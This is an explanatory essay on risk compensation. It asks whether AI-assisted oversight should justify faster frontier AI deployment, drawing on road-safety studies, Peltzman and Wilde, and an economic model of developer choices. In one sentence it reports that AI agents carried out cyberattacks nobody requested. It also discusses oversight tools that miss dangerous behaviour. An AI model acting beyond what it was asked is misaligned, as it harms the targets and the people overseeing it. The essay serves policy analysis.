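# Risk compensation when AI-assisted oversight is used to justify faster AI deployment

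## What is the proposal, and what is risk compensation?

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when a safety measure makes an activity safer, or only makes it seem safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely. Economists and psychologists have studied it mainly on roads and disagree about its size, but the question applies to any field where one party improves a safeguard and another decides how much to rely on it.

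AI companies release more capable systems every few months, while the legislatures and agencies that might supervise them take years to act. One remedy is AI-assisted oversight, in which regulators, auditors and companies' own safety staff use AI tools to review documents, test models, monitor how they are used and reach decisions. Faster oversight could then be used to justify faster AI development. Whether that would be safe depends on how much of the gain from better oversight the extra speed uses up.

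### The gap between AI and its overseers

Some delay between an invention and the rules for it is normal. The American Academy of Actuaries, a US professional body, calls the delay a "pacing problem" only when it becomes unreasonable. The European Union ran into this problem while writing its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and negotiators were still arguing over the most capable "frontier" models in the last weeks of talks, according to a contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The contributor sees two ways to solve the problem, speeding up oversight or slowing down the technology.

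Some people inside the industry also complain that policymaking is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can spend several years on a single act. Amodei's company sells this technology, but people with other commitments share his diagnosis. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, point to an episode from the same month, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two strongest models and the company switched them off for everybody within hours. *Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a more extreme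 scenario in which technological growth speeds up thirtyfold and governments have to deal with a century's worth of inventions in a few years.

AI might help close the gap because much of an overseer's work is reading, testing and watching. Caleb Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, likes the idea of congressional committees using cryptography to check the reasoning logs of the government's AI systems while keeping the contents confidential. He offers this in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* as one example of stronger supervision of the executive. But Weyl and his co-authors cite economists who argue that once AI makes text and code nearly free, the scarce resource is the human capacity to check them. AI tools give a regulator more analysis, but they do the same for the companies whose submissions it must read.

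Safety depends on oversight speed, meaning how quickly an overseer can detect a problem, assess it and act, compared with how quickly the problem grows. The difference is the safety margin, which is the spare capacity or time between normal operation and the point at which nobody can still prevent the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability takes twelve months to go from first warning sign to serious harm, and that a regulator needs six months to respond. The margin is six months. If AI tools cut the response to three months, the margin grows to nine. But if AI progress also doubles in speed, the twelve months shrink to six and the margin falls to three, half of what it was at the start, even though oversight has become twice as fast.

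Keeping the original six-month margin would allow progress to speed up by at most a third. The rule "oversight is twice as fast, so AI may go twice as fast" is therefore bad even when the improvement in oversight is real.

### Three views of what better oversight permits

Advocates of stronger oversight disagree about what it implies for pace and permitted pace. Pace is how fast developers build or release more capable AI. The permitted pace is the fastest pace that a law, a regulator or a company's own policy allows.

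Some writers, including Watney, want better oversight but draw no conclusion about the pace of frontier AI. Watney argues for quickly building "wise, capable institutions", including third-party auditors, an accident investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, and an observatory that would use large amounts of computing power to find out how far the strongest models can be pushed on dangerous tasks. He says the observatory would give society more time to harden its defences, so it would add to the safety margin. He also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to be properly funded at about $84 million a year. He does not say that frontier developers could then go faster. Weyl and his co-authors argue similarly for "reverse alignment", which means redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that societies can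 absorb AI. They want heavy investment in this work and do not tie it to speeding up or slowing down AI.

Watney defines a capable institution as one that can accomplish the goals it sets. A wise institution, in his definition, exercises good judgement under uncertainty and knows what it does not know. AI tools seem more likely to make institutions capable than wise, at least at first. For example, an agency can process ten times as many applications without getting any better at recognising unusual ones.

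A second group holds that companies should move faster only after oversight has improved. The fullest statement of this view is Amodei's own *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published three months after the Treebeard essay. It argues that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. By pacing, Amodei means that companies take the time to make a model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training.

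At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation. The details here come from Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. For an initial 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Amodei suggests that an agency such as CAISI might set the thresholds, but he proposes no values for them.

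Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, similarly said on a podcast that developers may have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could throttle development. A research note from Forethought sets out a plan for the United States to pause frontier development for one month at a threshold fixed in advance, and to convene other countries during that month to draft treaties. The author wants the threshold to come late enough that delegates can make good use of AI in their deliberations. In this plan, AI-assisted oversight is the reason for the timing of the pause, and development resumes only after the delegates have had the chance to use it.

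Some people would keep the limit however much oversight improved. Forethought's 2024 collection floats a cap on technological and economic growth at five times the 2023 rate, whatever the quality of government. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Under a fixed cap or a ban, a better regulator would make the world safer without any increase in speed, because the rule doesn't allow one.

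Under the oversight-first view, by contrast, somebody has to declare that safety has caught up, and people disagree about who that should be. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific commentator on AI, considers even the standard that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "woefully inadequate", and his *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues at length with Amodei on such points. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he proposes to slow. Karpf's complaint is about legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a decision as rightfully made, which depends on who decided, by what procedure, and with what chance to be heard and to appeal. AI-assisted oversight can damage legitimacy even where it improves accuracy, since a company or a citizen may find a machine's verdict hard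 to contest. Amodei proposed in June that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

The third view is that better oversight justifies raising the permitted pace now, because the overseers' new tools make the old waiting times obsolete. None of the writers above says this about frontier AI. That is weak evidence that nobody does, but the view seems easier to find in what organisations do than in what authors defend.

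Read alone, the part of Amodei's June essay on medicine can look like a defence of the proposal. He writes that for downstream applications of AI he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing important risks. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to send many more candidates into it. He wants agencies to work out now what evidence would let them accept AI methods in place of slow experiments, such as predicting toxicity instead of testing on several animal species, or using synthetic control groups so that trials need fewer patients. This is quite close to arguing that better assessment tools justify faster approval, but it concerns drugs, and agencies would adopt the methods only once they work. His case also rests partly on his expectation that the products will be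 safer and more effective than sceptical agencies assume.

For frontier models the same essay points the opposite way. Amodei asks for mandatory third-party testing of models above a threshold of computing power, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government should be able to block a release that fails, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. A reader who cites the essay for faster AI releases has taken an argument about medicines and applied it to the machines that design them. (Watney draws a similar line, incidentally: he hopes that more capable institutions would streamline trials of AI-designed drugs, and makes no such promise to the AI companies.)

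Deployment can also speed up without any reference to oversight. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its forces to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. *The 30-Day problem*, by the Oxford policy student Enow, uses this directive to ask whether democracies can keep up without weakening their safeguards. Such a deadline puts pressure on everyone who holds one of the other views, and makes each new testing tool a way to meet it.

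### Risk compensation and its neighbours

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of new car safety rules by driving more dangerously. Many writers use "Peltzman effect" and "risk compensation" interchangeably. Reserving "Peltzman effect" for responses to safety regulations is more useful, because AI developers may also respond to safeguards they built themselves.

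The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. He thought people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. If so, a safety measure has no lasting benefit unless it changes the target. Risk compensation alone doesn't imply this, since it may offset anything from a tenth of a safety gain to all of it. A lay account on Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, adds that the danger sometimes moves to other people.

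Risk compensation need not be a mistake. The economist Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) stresses that a well-informed decision-maker who values both speed and safety can sensibly respond to a safety improvement by moving faster. Popular definitions can make compensation sound like a mistake because they tend to focus on perception. The one that Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* endorses, for example, says that people feel safer and therefore feel able to make riskier decisions. A commenter on Trammell's piece observes that a project's net effect can be negative when people believe it cuts risk by far more than it really does. For AI-assisted oversight, the worrying case is a tool that produces long, confident reports but misses the dangerous behaviour, while companies and the public relax because of the reports.

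Three other ideas are easily confused with risk compensation. Suppose a regulator adopts an AI tool that catches dangerous behaviour in new models twice as often as its staff used to. A developer that now releases a more capable model sooner, because the regulator will probably catch any serious fault, is compensating for risk. If the developer releases sooner because a pass from the regulator shields it from lawsuits, that is moral hazard, the habit of taking more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A useless tool with the same legal effect would give the developer the same incentive. Diario TI reports that under Amodei's November proposals, regulation should not exempt companies from civil liability, which would guard against moral hazard.

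A developer might instead keep its release dates and dismiss half of its own testers because the regulator now does their job. Trammell, following standard usage, calls this the crowding out of safety work and reserves "risk compensation" for cases where outside safety work leads a company to push capabilities further. Both can happen at once, and they can look alike because each leaves the world with less safety than the new tool seemed likely to provide. They need different remedies, since a limit on deployment speed doesn't stop a company from dismissing its testers.

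The rebound effect comes from the study of energy. Better insulation makes a warm room cheaper, so people turn up the heating and lose part of the expected saving. The effect concerns the use of a resource rather than exposure to danger. In the regulator's case, a rebound would mean that cheap AI reviews led the agency to run so many more of them that its computing bill went up. The mechanism is still close to risk compensation, and Trammell similarly describes safety work as something that can lower the "price" of capabilities and so lead a developer to choose more of them.

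None of that can happen unless the developer was holding back. Restraint is the gap between the pace a developer chooses and the pace it would choose if safety were no concern. A company already moving as fast as it can has no restraint to give up, so better oversight makes it safer with no offsetting loss. Another commenter told Trammell that he saw no meaningful restraint, and Trammell agreed that there was not much at the time but expected that to change. It may have changed already, since Altman said that OpenAI was forced to pause its own model training after the July attacks.

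### Measuring what is lost

The offset share is the fraction of a safety measure's expected benefit that people lose by changing their behaviour. Take a measure of expected harm, in any unit. Without better oversight the harm would be 10 a year. Better oversight would cut it to 5 if the pace of AI stayed fixed, so the expected benefit is 5. But the pace rises in response, and harm settles at 8. The realised benefit is 2, and the other 3 have gone:

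offset share = (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 60%

In general, the offset share is the harm after the pace has adjusted, minus the harm expected at a fixed pace, divided by the full expected benefit. At 0%, nobody has changed their behaviour. At 100%, harm is back at 10 and the measure has only increased speed. If harm had settled at 11, the offset share would be 120% and the measure would have backfired. At 60%, the measure reduces harm by less than promised, but harm has still fallen by a fifth.

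Someone has to estimate the 5, because nobody can observe a world in which the pace did not change. If the estimate overstates what the AI tools could do, the offset share will be too high, and developers will be blamed for cancelling a benefit that never existed. The offset share also leaves out any good that the extra speed does, such as an earlier medicine, so a high share does not by itself show that the bargain was bad. And it counts crowding out along with risk compensation unless somebody separates them.

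Better oversight can lower the risk per step while the risk per year rises. Risk per step is the chance of serious harm for each unit of AI progress, such as a major new model, and risk per year is the chance for each calendar year. Suppose the 10 units of harm in the example above come from ten steps a year at 1 unit each. Better oversight halves the risk per step to 0.5, so harm falls to 5. If developers then take sixteen steps a year, harm rises to 8, as in the example. At twenty steps, it is back to 10. At twenty-five, it is 12.5, higher than before oversight improved, even though every developer can still truthfully say that each step is twice as safe.

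The smaller the improvement in oversight, the less the pace has to rise to cancel it. If oversight cuts the risk per step by a fifth, a 25% rise in pace cancels the gain, whereas if it cuts the risk by nine-tenths, the pace would have to rise tenfold. This arithmetic understates the risk of moving faster, because it assumes that the risk per step does not depend on pace. In the example of the regulator with three months to respond, faster progress also shrank the margin, which would raise the risk of every step.

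Risk compensation can occur even under the oversight-first view. Amodei's proposed rule would hold back a model above a capability threshold unless safety had improved to match, and its effect would depend on how the agency interpreted "match". Suppose the agency took it to mean that expected harm per year must not rise. Each advance in oversight would then permit just enough additional capability to bring harm back to its old level, so the offset share would be 100% by design, as in Wilde's thermostat model. If the agency instead applied the test to each model separately, yearly harm could rise as companies released more models, even if every release complied. Either version would probably be better than the race Amodei fears, in which capability outruns safety. But for better oversight to reduce harm, the rule would have to require safety improvements that more than offset the added capability.

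## How much of a safety gain do people use up?

Most attempts to measure an offset share come from road safety research, where governments record deaths and researchers know when each safety device arrived. The estimates range from below zero, meaning people became more careful, to well over 100%. Peltzman started the debate over these estimates.

### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit new cars with seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman objected that these studies assumed people would go on driving as before. The LibreTexts economics textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation* quotes his alternative,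 in which drivers trade some safety for "driving intensity" (speed, thrills and so on). A safer car allows more intensity for the same danger, so drivers choose more of it.

Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules by fitting an equation to American death rates from 1947 to 1965, using economic and other variables, and projecting it over the first years of regulation. Actual deaths roughly matched the projection. He concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete", or an offset share of about 100%. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), deaths of vehicle occupants had fallen while deaths of pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen. That pattern appeared in the national figures over time but not in his comparison between states.

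Peltzman inferred more dangerous driving from the number of deaths rather than from observing drivers, so his result depended on the accuracy of the projection. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations, when rebuilt, were too unstable to support any prediction. Some of the variables looked arbitrary, and others were so closely correlated that nobody could separate their effects. Americans were also buying many more motorcycles in those years, which could explain the rise in motorcyclists' deaths.

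Injury researcher Leon Robertson made the most damaging criticism. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), he rejected both Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour and his statistics. He brought better data in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), which covered 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and controlled for vehicle type and age. If safer cars made their drivers reckless, those cars should have been involved in more pedestrian and motorcyclist deaths per mile. They were involved in somewhat fewer, and far fewer of their own occupants died.

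Economists who shared Peltzman's approach found a smaller effect than he had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used national data over time and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits "appear to swamp" it. Peltzman came to accept much of the criticism. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the question and says his critics dispute the size of the response, not its existence. His colleague Randall Kroszner writes in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that seat belts did save lives, though more reckless driving cancelled part of the benefit.

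### Wilde's target risk

Under Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people normally use up all of a safety gain because they return to a target level of risk. They set this target by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of risky behaviour against those of safe behaviour. Wilde (1994) concludes in *Target risk* that anti-lock brakes, airbags and seat-belt laws cannot have the intended effect because they do not change people's willingness to take risks.

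Wilde's favourite evidence came from countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. When Sweden did so in 1967, almost everyone expected more crashes. Motor insurance claims fell by about 40%, then returned to normal over six weeks, while deaths took roughly two years to return to normal. In the printed debate *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless), Wilde explains that drivers were cautious until they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but it doesn't show that they were returning to a fixed target level of risk, because crashes would have followed the same pattern if drivers had simply got used to the new side of the road.

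Wilde also argued that a government could lower people's target level of risk by paying them to be safe. Two American mines ran incentive plans, which researchers followed for 11 and 12 years. According to Wilde, days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of the starting level at one mine and about 2% at the other, and the savings were between 13 and 28 times the cost. These falls are large, but ordinary incentives would also be expected to reduce accidents. Workers who stand to lose a bonus may also report fewer of their injuries.

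A driving-simulator experiment from 1994 is more useful, because the experimenters varied the incentives themselves. Twenty-four people drove under high or low speed limits and paid either fifty cents or two dollars for each accident. Higher limits and lower speeding fines made them drive faster without causing more accidents, while the higher charge per accident led to far fewer accidents. Both results fit Wilde's theory. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so the drivers risked only a small sum of money.

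Wilde's boldest claim was that between 1927 and 1987, US road deaths per kilometre driven fell by a factor of about nine while deaths per head of population showed no clear trend. In their rebuttal, *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety argued that no mechanism could hold deaths per head constant. A thermostat sends a signal to a furnace, but drivers do not receive the national death rate and adjust their speed to it. They also pointed out that deaths per head had fallen by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% since, a total fall of about 39%.

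This disagreement is partly about which denominator to use. Deaths per kilometre correspond to the risk per step, and deaths per head to the risk per year. According to LibreTexts, American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, yet 36,254 people died on the roads in 1994 and 36,650 in 2018. Extra driving offset the fall in the death rate, but most of it probably had little to do with safer cars, since the population and the economy were also growing, so it would be wrong to call it risk compensation.

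Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, was the harshest critic of risk homeostasis theory. In his book chapter *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), he notes that deaths per unit of distance were more than 800% higher on one class of rural road than on urban interstate motorways. If drivers kept to a target risk per hour, adjusting for speed and severity would bring that difference close to zero, but no such adjustment could. Evans later calculated that American deaths per distance travelled fell by 94% between 1921 and 2002. O'Neill and Williams quote him as saying that homeostasis "commands about as much credence as the flat earth hypothesis".

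Wilde's defenders can fall back on the claim that people hold perceived risk constant. Evans objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because nobody can measure perceived risk well enough. Another objection to Wilde, that drivers lack a regular feedback signal, has less force outside driving, because a regulator or a company can receive a regular count of incidents and set its policy by it.

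### Brakes and belts

Evans wanted a way to record what drivers did without assuming why. He wrote the result of a safety measure as

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

where the expected change is what engineers would predict if nobody altered their behaviour, and *f* measures the response. The offset share is *f* with its sign reversed. If *f* is −0.4, drivers have used up 40% of the gain, and if it is −1 they have used up all of it. A positive *f* means that people became more careful and the measure did better than expected. Evans assembled 24 comparisons, among them some where safety was expected to fall. They landed in every region, from more benefit than expected to outright harm, although he thought most of the data too rough to give a precise number.

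Drivers tend to use up part of the safety gain from improvements they can feel at the wheel. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than those without, but not fast enough to use up the additional grip. In an experiment by Evans and Robert Herman, people in a stationary car decided when it was too late to cross in front of an approaching one. Stronger acceleration should have added half a second to their safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of the gain.

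The Munich taxi trial is the best-known study of this kind because it came close to a proper experiment. Anti-lock brakes let a driver steer during an emergency stop and usually shorten it. An analysis of German crash records had predicted that fitting them to every car could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without the brakes. Cabs with them had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and the total was nearly the same. Wilde counted crashes and read this as homeostasis. Evans looked at injuries and concluded that harm had fallen, though by less than expected, because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented.

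Random assignment matters here because buyers choose their own brakes. German insurers found higher crash rates among cars with anti-lock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers bought them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2010 that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash, but careful riders may have been more likely to buy them.

Seat belts were central to Peltzman's argument, but they produced much less compensation. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, use rose from 16% to 77%. Observers measured speed, following distance, left turns in front of oncoming traffic and behaviour at amber lights, both there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Driving changed in similar ways in the two provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers went more slowly on expressways afterwards. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav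 studied belt laws across the United States and found no evidence that higher belt use significantly affected driving behaviour. They concluded that the laws unambiguously reduced deaths. Evans estimated *f* for compulsory belts at between −0.1 and 0.2, so at worst drivers gave back a tenth of the benefit.

In one Dutch trial, however, "hard-core" non-users of seat belts drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later after researchers asked them to buckle up. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, whose author had earlier run a similar test with go-karts, takes this as confirmation that compensation is real but says it doesn't cancel the benefits of protection. The trial's volunteers were an unusual group who knew an experimenter had asked them to change. The Newfoundland figures deserve more weight as a guide to what a law does because they cover everybody on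 the road, including reluctant users.

Evans attributes the difference between brakes and belts to what the driver can feel. Better brakes or headlights change driving minute by minute, so people respond. A belt only matters in a crash, which for most drivers is a remote possibility. He found no case in which road users responded measurably to a change they couldn't see, such as a beam inside a car door. O'Neill and Williams make the same distinction, and add that someone who drives more recklessly because the car has airbags still has to pay for damage to the car.

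People can also take more risk because of a safety measure that doesn't protect them. In a five-year study of 400 marked and 400 unmarked pedestrian crossings, cars hit 177 people at the marked crossings and 31 at the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer while approaching drivers took no more care than before. If so, the paint produced no safety gain for pedestrians to use up.

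### Helmets, masks and vaccines

Under Evans's distinction, we would expect little compensation for cycle helmets, because they don't affect how a bicycle handles. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of meta-analyses, reports that one team adjusted its estimate of the helmets' benefit for a hypothetical increase in risk-taking and got nearly the same answer. The evidence that helmets increase risk-taking comes mostly from the laboratory. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) asked volunteers to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet scored higher on tests of risk-taking, although it could not have protected them from anything in the tests. This result does not show that cyclists ride more dangerously when they wear helmets.

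Walker had earlier recorded about 2,500 vehicles overtaking him on his bicycle in England, and found that they passed 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet. Here the people who took more risk were the drivers, who thought the cyclist was better protected. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, a 2013 re-analysis, looked at passes closer than a metre, allowed for Walker's distance from the kerb, and found that the effect disappeared. Walker disputes the re-analysis. He was the only cyclist in the data, so a study with other riders would settle the matter better than further analysis of the same data.

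Researchers ran many more tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, with results that seem to conflict. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) compared phone-location data before and after American states and counties ordered people to wear masks. People under the orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often, though the overall effect on transmission was unclear. *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Seres, Balleyer and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment in which people kept further away from someone in a mask. A Dutch study, *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, found no effect, while *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer, but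 that compensation was "at best partial".

Some of this conflict may arise because the studies measure different things. The distance people keep from others shows how much risk they take in one encounter, and time away from home affects how many encounters they have. A study of distances would miss the change if people were just as careful in each shop but visited three shops instead of one.

Vaccine studies can help show whether people respond to their own protection or to other people's. *Reduction of Precautionary Behaviour following Vaccination against COVID-19* (Desrichard, Moussaoui and Ofosu, 2022) followed 765 people in Britain from before the vaccination programme until about five months after it began. Self-reported use of 14 precautions declined no more among the vaccinated than among the 178 who had not had an injection. *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and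 contacts in the UK* likewise found that behaviour was unrelated to a person's own vaccination, but that people took more risks as vaccination rates rose in the wider population. If that holds elsewhere, studies that compare protected with unprotected individuals will miss some compensation, because both groups take more risks.

### When people compensate

In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund tried to explain this mixed record. He said people are likely to compensate when they notice a safety measure, it affects them, and they have both a reason to change their behaviour and the ability to do so. These conditions explain most of the road results. Drivers cannot notice a beam inside a door, and although they notice a seat belt, it barely affects how the car drives. Better brakes meet every condition for a driver in a hurry, such as a Munich taxi driver, but someone stuck in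 slow traffic cannot make much use of them.

The reason to change behavior varies between people as well as between safety measures. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a 2023 study using complete national records from Israel, found that cars with certain safety systems got more speeding tickets. The link held only among cars that also had parking tickets, which the study used as a sign that someone tends to break rules. An average offset can therefore hide a large response from a few people already inclined to take risks. That would matter a lot for AI, where the least cautious company might respond more strongly than the others.

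By Hedlund's conditions, AI-assisted oversight would often invite compensation. A developer can see that a review took two weeks instead of two months, the shorter review affects its release date, and it has commercial reasons to release sooner. Whether it can do so depends on how fast it is allowed to deploy. Compensation would be less likely if an outside auditor ran a monitoring tool without disclosing how much the tool had improved, because the developer wouldn't see the added protection, just as drivers don't see the beam inside a car door.

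Barry Pless, a paediatrician who joined Robertson against Wilde in their printed debate, argues that people have repeatedly used the fear of compensation to oppose safety measures that worked. Opponents of compulsory safety equipment on trains reasoned this way in the nineteenth century. O'Neill and Williams object to Wilde's use of a study in which childproof caps did not reduce poisonings. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates that child-resistant packaging has saved more than 700 children from poisoning by aspirin and prescription drugs alone. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization worried that masks would create a false sense of security, and the Dutch mask researchers think such worries may have delayed protective measures. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019) urges health workers to drop the concept of risk compensation when they discuss pills that prevent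 HIV.

Pless's point is strong because the error can lead to deaths. Suppose a measure would save 100 people and compensation would use up 30% of the gain. Rejecting the measure because it would save fewer people than expected would lead to 70 avoidable deaths. The same reasoning would apply to anyone who opposed better AI oversight only because developers might respond by taking more risks. It does not support raising the permitted pace of deployment, since that would use up the gain deliberately.

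### Where speed or output pays

Humphry Davy's safety lamp of 1815 is often cited as an example of a safety gain that people used up. The lamp surrounded its flame with wire gauze so that it was less likely to ignite the gas in a mine. Writers on risk often say that it led to more deaths, because mine owners used it to work seams that had been too dangerous before. The figures usually quoted come from a parliamentary committee of 1835, which reported 447 mining deaths in Durham and Northumberland in the eighteen years before 1816 and 538 in the eighteen years after, a rise of about a fifth.

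That is poor evidence for an offset above 100%. Coal output was also growing, so deaths per ton may well have fallen. The early records were incomplete, and there was no comparison group of similar mines without the lamp. Early lamps could also fail in a strong draught, so some miners may have died because the lamp was less safe than people believed. It is more plausible that owners opened gassier seams than that the lamp made mining deadlier overall. Road studies rarely capture this kind of response, in which a safety device makes people willing to start an activity they would otherwise have avoided.

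Motor racing has much better data, and its drivers have an obvious reason to use up any added safety. Evans reports that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at 1,400 times the rate of ordinary drivers per unit of distance. He doubts that the same process governs both groups, because a racing driver profits enormously from going slightly faster. In 2007, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that drivers in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison studied a head-and-neck restraint that NASCAR had made compulsory. The Fraser Institute quotes their 2010 finding that it "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" while the number of accidents per race rose.

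The two NASCAR papers show drivers taking more risk, and more clearly than any evidence from public roads. Trammell's notes on risk compensation cite both as especially strong evidence of a large effect. But the offset share was close to zero for serious injuries to drivers, which the restraint was meant to prevent. The added harm came from more accidents, which a neck restraint cannot prevent and which endanger other people and wreck cars. The racing evidence therefore supports a larger response where speed wins prizes, but not the claim that the response always eliminates the safety gain.

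On ordinary roads, people usually use up only part of a safety gain. Later studies have generally put the offset below half of the direct benefit. It is close to nothing for compulsory seat belts but can reach about three-quarters for a single manoeuvre, such as crossing in front of traffic. Full homeostasis, in which people use up the whole gain, has little support as a general law. The cases that come near it or go beyond it, such as the Munich crash counts and the painted crossings, either look different once researchers count injuries or involve protection that people overestimated. None of these studies followed competitors who could lose their market to a rival that used its safety gain for speed.

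## When would AI developers use up all of a safety gain?

Economists have studied competing AI developers mostly with mathematical models. These models can't measure the offset share in any real industry, but they can show the conditions under which developers would use up all of a safety gain, or more than all of it.

### One developer with no rivals

Trammell's notes on risk compensation contain the simplest model. A single developer decides how capable a system to build and how widely to deploy it, which the model combines into one number, C. People outside the company have already done an amount S of safety work, and the developer knows how much. The system then either causes a catastrophe or does not. The chance of survival, meaning no catastrophe, is

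P = exp(−C/S)

More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises that chance at any given level of capability. A capability of C = 0 represents the most capable system that carries no risk, so a developer that chooses C = 0 may still be selling something useful.

If the catastrophe happens, the developer's payoff is 0. If it does not, the payoff is C + k, where k is the value that the developer places on life without the risky system, compared with the catastrophe. The developer therefore picks C to maximise

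exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The derivative with respect to C is exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]. It equals zero when C + k = S, which gives

C = S − k

When S is smaller than k, the developer does best by choosing C = 0.

Suppose k = 1. With S = 1, the developer chooses C = 0 and survival is certain. With S = 2, it chooses C = 1 and the probability of survival falls to exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. With S = 4, it chooses C = 3 and the probability falls to about 0.47. Both doublings of safety work make catastrophe more likely. If the developer had stayed at C = 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, the probability of survival would have risen to about 0.78, so the offset share for that step is about 178%.

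One more unit of capability, C, lowers the developer's chance of survival by a fraction 1/S, where S is its safety work, and raises its payoff by a fraction 1/(C + k). Doubling S halves the first fraction, so the developer adds capability until C + k has also doubled. With k = 1, C rises from 1 to 3 as C + k rises from 2 to 4, so capability triples when safety work doubles.

The result depends heavily on k. A developer with k = 0, who thinks life without the system is as bad as the catastrophe, always chooses C = S, so survival stays at 0.37 regardless of how much safety work is done. Risk stays constant, as in Wilde's thermostat, but because of the developer's preferences rather than a set target. With k below zero, safety work does raise survival. Safety work therefore backfires most with developers who are content with the world as it is. These developers are still the safer ones in the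 model. At S = 2, survival is 0.61 with k = 1, 0.37 with k = 0 and 0.22 with k = −1.

The developer's expected payoff still rises, from 1 to about 1.2 and then to 1.9, as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4. Trammell points out a similar pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anybody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now.

### Ceilings and false beliefs

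Aviation also shows where the model stops applying. Once aeroplanes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer. Pilots did not cancel that improvement by flying recklessly, because they had little to gain from doing so. Trammell's formula assumes that a developer's benefits keep growing without limit as capability increases, and few activities are like that.

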